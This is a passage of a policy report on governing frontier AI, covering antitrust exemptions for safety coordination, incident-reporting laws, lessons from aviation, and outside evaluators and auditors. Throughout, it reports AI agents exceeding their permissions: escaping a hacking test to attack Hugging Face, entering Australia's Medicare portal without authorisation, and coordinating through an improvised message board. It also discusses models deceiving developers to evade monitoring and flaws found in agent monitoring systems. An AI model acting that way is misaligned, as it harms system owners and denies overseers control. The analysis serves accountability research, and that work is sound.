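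The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, it guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures and standards organisations by the rule of reason, and it limits damages. Companies that notify the agencies of a joint venture are liable only for actual damages, rather than triple that amount. This could suit a shared testing laboratory. However, the act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a slowdown would. It also doesn't extend a standards organisation's protection to the companies that take part in it.

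Developers could once consult the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under these, the agencies would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. A project between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might not have met that condition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety, but it does not appear to have issued any by early December.

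A stronger exemption exists in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It protects companies that carry out a voluntary agreement initiated by the president. The attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would work. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement, and the attorney general reports on it to Congress every year. The Trump administration has used Section 708 for munitions and nuclear fuel. It could in principle do the same for AI, and the agreement would get far more public scrutiny than a private one. But President Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax".

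Without an exemption, developers can reduce their legal risk by writing down a narrow purpose, having an intermediary remove commercial plans from messages, letting other companies join on published criteria, and leaving each member to decide alone how to respond. Members changing their release dates soon after a meeting is one sign that these precautions are failing. Lawyers can also be too cautious and remove so much from warnings that engineers can't use them.

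### The dispute over Amodei's essay

The legal question became a public argument on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted developers to spend enough time testing and securing their best models before releasing them or using them to build successors, but he did not call for a complete halt. According to Holland & Knight, his two main reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI faster than safety research could keep up, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown existing safeguards were inadequate.

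He proposed three steps. First, developers would give independent evaluators continuing access to their work, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, they might agree that a model able to break into computer systems must pass certain tests before they develop it further, or they might limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on worldwide limits and ways to check that they are followed.

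The antitrust problem arises in the second step. Amodei acknowledged that antitrust law hinders some of the most useful kinds of coordination, and that developers would need the government's help with them. In a footnote, he suggested that officials could mediate between the companies or waive antitrust rules.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane said three days later that his company, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit. He compared their work to safety cooperation between airlines. Existing law probably allows most of what he described. Amodei was asking about limits on development itself, which would be like airlines agreeing to fly fewer planes rather than sharing accident reports, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

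Antitrust officials mostly considered existing law sufficient for safety collaboration. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, also suggested that no change was needed and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

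The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile, saying he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He said that combining an exemption with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to keep challengers out. According to PYMNTS's summary of a report in The Hill, some smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

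A voluntary slowdown among the leading companies would not by itself protect them, since companies outside it could catch up. Ferguson's objection is stronger if the leaders also write rules that everyone must follow. The same concern applies to licensing. The breadth of the exemption the companies want also matters. PYMNTS describes Amodei's proposal as a narrow waiver for safety standards. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

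There is little evidence that antitrust law keeps developers from sharing hazard information. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their sharing agreement without an exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Embarrassment, liability and commercial secrecy are at least as plausible as reasons for silence. An exemption might still be useful because, as Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says, if companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

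### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Gandhi was supporting a bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced in July, before Amodei's essay. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt information sharing and agreements to slow down. It lists the qualifying risks, including theft by certain foreign countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. A warning that AI agents had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, would probably qualify.

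Under the bill, companies could share information about these risks in good faith, as long as they had no other substantial purpose. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. This part of the bill would not permit price-fixing, market allocation or boycotts.

Before jointly delaying or limiting AI work, companies would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply. The bill covers limits on development, training, testing and release, although the summary in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) mentions only deployment. Including testing makes sense after the summer's incidents, because developers might need to suspend a dangerous kind of test together.

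An earlier House version, Representative Bob Latta's proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would give companies less freedom and regulators more control.

| | Banks–Schiff bill | Latta's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about a slowdown | Coordinate or make agreements | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate their strategies |
| Who must receive notice | Head of the Antitrust Division | Attorney general and FTC |
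| Who can ask a court to stop them | Attorney general | Attorney general or FTC |
| What removes protection against such a request | Companies fail to prove good faith and a safety purpose, or the attorney general shows that their actions would probably increase overall risk | Either agency decides that they are acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive |

Under either version, a rival or customer could still sue, and the companies would have to prove that they qualified. That could be difficult for a slowdown, because it might also save them money or protect a lead. Both versions would keep the notices from the public. Secrecy makes sense for an unfixed flaw, but it would make it hard for outsiders to tell a safety pause from a cartel. The public could at least be told that a pause exists and when it will end, though neither version expressly requires an end date.

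The bill's best chance of passing this year is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Reports differ on whether it has been included. NDTV Profit's September story cited a person familiar with the matter who said it had. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but the headline suggests that it may not have survived.

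By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A month later, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). On 1 December Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports. The final text therefore appears unsettled, and no antitrust exemption for AI safety is yet law. If Congress does not pass an exemption before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

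## Reporting incidents to a public authority

A May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response. A developer reports an incident when it meets set criteria, and normally a law requires the report. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it, and the developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, revoking the stolen credentials was incident response. OpenAI's public announcement, which led Anthropic to check its own records, served as information sharing. A notice to a regulator would have been incident reporting.

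The forum recommends keeping these activities apart. Companies would warn their rivals about flaws less often if each warning automatically created a duty to report the flaw. A law that forces companies to report doesn't give the authority people who can act on the reports. The forum would leave many near misses to voluntary sharing, because too many reports could bury the serious ones. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they benefit from narrow rules. Its advice on near misses therefore deserves more doubt than the rest.

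### Designing the duty

A law can define an incident by the harm it causes or by what the AI system did. Deaths and damage are easy to recognise, but under a harm-based rule, companies report only after the harm has happened. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 hurt nobody, so a harm-based rule would have missed it, even though its lesson could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. A behaviour-based rule might cover any model that enters an outside computer system without permission, whatever it does there. This catches problems earlier, but the drafters must describe the behaviour precisely enough for different companies to apply the rule the same way.

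Such a rule need not overwhelm the authority with reports. Anthropic's search of its hacking tests would have led to only three, but a rule that covered every attempt by a model to exceed its permissions might produce thousands. A law could require individual reports of successful break-ins and a quarterly summary of failed attempts, so that officials would still see any trend.

The drafters also have to decide whether the duty covers internal deployment. A duty that starts when a model goes on sale misses models that a developer uses only for its own research. New York's law covers internal use, and each report must state whether the incident was associated with such use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California asks for the same information. It also requires summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's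 *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

The choice of recipient caused part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI emailed its notice to a general address at an Australian government agency on 10 September. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report citing the BBC, says the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre. A law can avoid this by naming one office that staffs its contact line day and night.

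The forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must fully explain an incident's cause. Companies can instead send a brief first notice and add details later. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer updates its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Those who report incidents may want protection from publicity, penalties or both. California protects them from publicity by exempting incident reports from its public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53. Journalists therefore can't use that law to obtain a report, but the attorney general can still use one against the company that sent it.

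Finally, a law should specify what the authority does with a report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, that office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify individual companies. It has no explicit duty to warn other developers who might have the same problem.

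### The rules in force and the rules proposed

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes most of its definitions from SB 53 but gives companies much less time to report incidents. The European Union has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

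| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force since 1 January 2026 |
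| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
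| EU code of practice | As in the Act, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | As in the Act | None of its own | In use by companies that signed it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same harms as for general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for deaths; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authorities | Set by member states | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
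| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Covered incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | In committee |

The American state laws set high thresholds for reporting. Both define a catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. If a model escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it. The laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25.

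Published summaries of SB 53 disagree about who must report incidents and which incidents count. Davis Wright Tremaine limits the duty to large developers, but the statute applies it to every frontier developer and penalises only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists major property damage among the results of losing control of a model, but for loss of control the statute mentions only death or bodily injury.

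Deception is the only trigger in the state laws that doesn't require actual harm. According to the conditions quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, deception counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test designed to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue over whether the test was also designed to provoke deception of OpenAI.

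The EU's code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined in 2025, so it is bound by the Act's vaguer requirement to report "without undue delay" rather than the code's fixed deadlines.

Congress may change the American rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that would instead preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal rule does. She has not yet published the revised text.

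### Applying the rules to the Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending entered the Medicare statistics portal without permission. OpenAI says it learned of this in August and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The press accounts do not give the day of discovery, so the table shows the earliest and latest possible deadlines, based on discovery on 1 August and 31 August.

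| Rule | Was a report due? | Deadline if the rule had applied |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI | 16 August to 15 September |
| New York RAISE Act | No, because it had not taken effect; probably not even if it had | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | Arguable, because a break-in may be a serious cybersecurity breach, but the harm was small and happened in Australia | 6 August to 5 September under the code |
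| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because the rules were not yet in application and a research agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system | 16 August to 15 September |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | No, because it is only a bill; its coverage would depend on whether OpenAI was testing the agent and offered the system to customers | 16 August to 15 September |
| Australian law | No specific duty to report | None |

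OpenAI's email of 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline only if the company had discovered the break-in on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline by 7 to 37 days. No existing rule clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify the government, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

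Even a stronger reporting duty in California or the EU might not have helped the victim. OpenAI would have reported to Californian or EU officials, and neither set of rules guarantees that they would forward the report to the Australian government. Governments have only begun to set up channels for such warnings, including one between the United States and China. A reporting law can avoid this gap by requiring the developer to notify both the authority and the organisation whose system its model entered.

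A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't speed up discovery. It could have shortened the 10 to 40 days OpenAI took to report the break-in, but not the 32 to 91 days OpenAI took to find it. Such a deadline can even give companies a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law also requires monitoring or starts the deadline period when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

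### Australia's Rapid Review

The Australian government ordered a quick review of the Medicare incident in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. It accepted all of them but did not release the review. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The reports would cover misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and break-ins by AI agents. Because behaviour would trigger a report, the requirement would probably have covered the Medicare incident without any argument about harm.

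Under Recommendation 4, the government would explore ways to encourage timely reports of near misses, for example by protecting developers and others who come forward. The model is Australia's existing "limited use" rule for cyberattacks. When a company tells the national cyber agency about an attack, regulators can't use the agency's information as evidence against the company in most enforcement cases. The company can still face penalties if regulators find the evidence elsewhere.

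In October, Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended protecting information that companies disclose voluntarily. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report would extend that protection to information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. This is sensible, since a company forced to report has even more reason to fear incriminating itself. Regulators could still investigate independently, but they would know from the disclosure where to look, so the law would need to settle who has to prove that later evidence was found independently.

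Recommendation 8 could work against this protection. It proposes a criminal offence that would apply when a company's model causes harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". If a developer reports a near miss and a similar model later causes damage, prosecutors could use the report to argue that the developer failed to take reasonable steps. The government could reduce this conflict by letting a prompt report, followed by a documented fix, count in the company's favour.

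The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator and require "rapid" notice of incidents, but most of the design is undecided. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that ministers have not defined an incident, set a deadline or specified which companies are covered, and that their announcement did not mention limited-use protection. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that notify the regulator in a timely way should nevertheless get some protection from penalties.

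The House of Commons business committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### What aviation can teach

American aviation has collected reports of near misses for fifty years. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

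The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant can describe an unsafe event in a confidential report. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can keep it as proof of filing. If the report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also add reports to a public database and publish lessons in a newsletter.

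People who report incidents to NASA get limited immunity. The FAA may not use their reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or doubts about a person's competence.

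The system received about 100,000 reports a year in the late 2010s and has received more than two million in total. These numbers do not measure how often unsafe events happen, since reports could increase because flying became more dangerous or because people trusted the system more. They also do not measure how many crashes the reports prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better instruments, training and air traffic control also contributed.

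The clearest lesson for AI is to keep the office that learns from mistakes separate from the office that punishes them. Filing an aviation report also doesn't replace the legal duty to report accidents to federal investigators. An AI law could likewise require companies to report serious incidents to a regulator and let individual engineers report near misses to a neutral body. Under such a law, the OpenAI employees who allowed the ExploitGym test to continue on 27 June could have described their decision without risking a penalty, and staff at another company might have recognised the same situation.

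Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation, because thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft but only a few companies train frontier models. An engineer who described hundreds of agents leaving each other notes on an improvised message board would have identified OpenAI to many readers. A neutral body could publish general lessons instead of individual reports, but engineers need technical details to find the same fault in their own systems.

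The FAA's immunity for pilots doesn't suit AI development well either. Pilots benefit directly when the FAA agrees not to suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, and probably worry more about losing their jobs or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Their employers worry about lawsuits and losing customers. The FAA's immunity does not protect anyone from a private lawsuit, so a reporting system for AI incidents would need different protections for staff and for companies.

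### How reporting fails

A narrow definition of a reportable incident can exclude the event that prompted the law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing an authority's annual summary with incidents in the news. If well-known incidents are missing from the summary, either the definition is too narrow or companies are failing to report incidents it covers.

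Fear of liability gives companies a reason to hide incidents, and a small fine for hiding them may not outweigh it. Suppose an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it became public, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. Reporting costs $50 million. Hiding costs, on average, 20% of the total of that $50 million and the fine, so the fine must be more than $200 million for reporting to be cheaper.

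California's maximum of $1 million is far below that. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act's daily penalty would pass $200 million after 100 days. Protecting companies that report incidents also lowers the cost of reporting. If protection reduced that cost to $25 million but did nothing for companies that hid incidents, a fine of $75 million would be enough. Officials may suspect that fear is affecting reports if companies send vague descriptions or reports tend to arrive just before a newspaper story.

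The authority that receives a report may also lack staff who can understand it. In California, reports go to an emergency office that mostly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, so it needs its own AI specialists or quick access to some. The best sign that the office is doing its job is that it questions the developer within days and warns others who may be at risk. Informed officials also have to pass on what they learn, which did not happen after Davis-Besse.

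Even if several authorities are competent, each may see only part of a problem. From January, a developer might have to report a serious enough incident to California, New York and the European Union, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The British committee heard that reporting arrangements were already fragmented. New York's new office can reduce the duplication by accepting federal rules as an alternative standard, according to Davis Polk, but there is no federal reporting law yet. A common form would help sooner, because states could adopt one without waiting for Congress.

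The incident report form should have a field for the contractors and outside software involved. Without it, four authorities that each received one developer's report about Irregular's tests would have had no reason to contact Irregular.

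## Outside evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

Incident reporting depends on a developer noticing a problem and describing it honestly. Outsiders with access to the company, and employees willing to speak, can report what the developer missed or left out. An evaluator tests a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, and sometimes whether the plan is good enough. A whistleblower is an employee who discloses something the company would have kept to itself.

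In June 2026 an evaluator could have tested whether OpenAI's agents were able to leave the ExploitGym test. An auditor could have looked up what OpenAI's rules required after the alarm on 27 June and asked the staff on call whether they had done it. An employee who disagreed with the decision to let the test continue could have reported it to an official.

Testing a model is different from auditing the company that built it, because a model can do well in a test even if the company ignores its own safety plan. People often confuse the two. METR had to correct this mistake about its own work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, writing that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

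### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, with results published in 2013. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions for the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan suspected that auditors were shaping their reports to please the plants that hired them, and ran the experiment with the regulator.

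The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new auditing system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, plants no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

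The new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of auditor, the payment or the checking mattered most. Technicians could also check the Gujarat auditors' results by repeating the measurements, whereas two competent assessors could disagree in good faith about whether an AI model would deceive its developer. That makes it harder to reward accuracy in AI audits. It also gives an auditor more room to please a client without lying outright, so the conflict of interest may be worse in AI than it was in Gujarat.

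AI developers currently choose their own assessors and often pay them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture probably doesn't meet.

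Ownership can create a similar conflict. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests some independence, but a firm has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might still want to buy it.

Nonprofits with their own funding avoid the payment problem, but they still depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model. A regulator could provide one by copying Gujarat's approach. It would collect a levy from developers, choose the auditors and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. Assigning auditors at random would make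 little difference with so few qualified ones, but the levy and the repeat checks could still help.

### What assessors may see

What an assessor can find out depends on its access. An assessor that can only send prompts to a model can test whether it helps with dangerous requests. Examining the model's internals, or running it without safeguards, makes the assessor more likely to find abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. To learn whether training rewarded bad behaviour, an assessor needs the training data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. An auditor needs incident records, internal messages and conversations with staff, and may not need access to the model.

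When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This kind of access suits a review of the company's reasoning, but the company supplies most of the evidence. In October 2026 METR argued that assessors running their own experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

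Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this kind of access on 12 September, Anthropic in Amodei's essay and OpenAI in Sam Altman's response to it. The table compares a pilot that OpenAI ran over the summer with what the two companies have arranged since making those promises.

| Arrangement | Team | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR, announced in October | Six researchers | Company laptops, offices and internal tools; Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Anthropic cannot block reports but may remove certain kinds of information; METR may describe what it removed |
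| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | Two researchers | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the assessors could not disclose the removals |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, announced in November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI picks the staff they may talk to | Two reports; OpenAI may request removals, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
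| OpenAI with Transluce, announced in November | Six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, says that METR is the only assessor in the highest of three access tiers. Assessors in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

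Under the October terms, Anthropic may remove certain information from METR's reports, including customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. In November, it removed evidence from METR's study of AI-driven research so as not to help rivals, and that evidence doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. It is uncertain whether the October terms governed that study, but if they did, the categories are broader than they sound. METR could at least tell readers that important evidence was missing.

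OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. METR will study misbehaviour only in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, so they are evaluators rather than auditors in the terms used here.

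Still, these agreements give outsiders evidence they did not have before. OpenAI describes them as a first phase (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), and Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, a question that no test of a released model could settle.

### Confidential findings

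An assessor has little power over a company if it cannot publicly describe the problems it finds. Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers will then know that information is missing, but not whether it concerns a trade secret or a failure.

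Secrecy can also keep a warning from others who need it. During the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only the summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Another developer with a similar monitoring system would have had to guess from the summary whether it had the same weaknesses.

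Contracts can reduce both problems by allowing an assessor to check the fixes and by listing whom it may warn without the developer's permission, such as a regulator, the victim of a break-in or other developers that might share the flaw. They can also set a date after which the assessor may publish. Companies have already given up some control over publication. In its spring pilot with four developers, METR did not need their approval to publish the industry-wide report, although it had needed approval for some earlier evaluations.

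### Audit laws in Illinois and California

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish safety plans but don't require outside audits of them. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an independent audit of whether a large developer follows its plan. The Illinois bill had passed by the time a federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

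A company can easily pass an audit against its own plan if the plan is undemanding. In September, twenty organisations asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Auditors could then measure a company against those standards as well as its own promises.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would as introduced have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its AI caused. This defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and an equally strong one to pick the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, to which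 the public could report their misconduct. It would not by itself have required any developer to undergo an audit.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create national audit duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. Developers in each tier would have that tier's duties and those of the tiers above it in the table.

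| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; report on internal use, normally every three months; hire an outside auditor every year |
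| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation for continuing assessment |

A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but less than $50 million in revenue would avoid both kinds of audit, however powerful its model. The bill covers more of the incidents companies must report than California's law does, because it includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the Medicare break-in, although the bill does not define loss of control.

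The annual auditor would check whether a developer has substantially complied with its own plan. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. The verification organisation would have the harder task of judging whether the plan, the company's management and its monitoring are adequate for both released and internal models. The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, and a sufficiently useful model could pass despite a substantial risk.

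At least every six months, verifiers would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion of the response. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

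The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Penalties for violations would reach up to $10 million a day.

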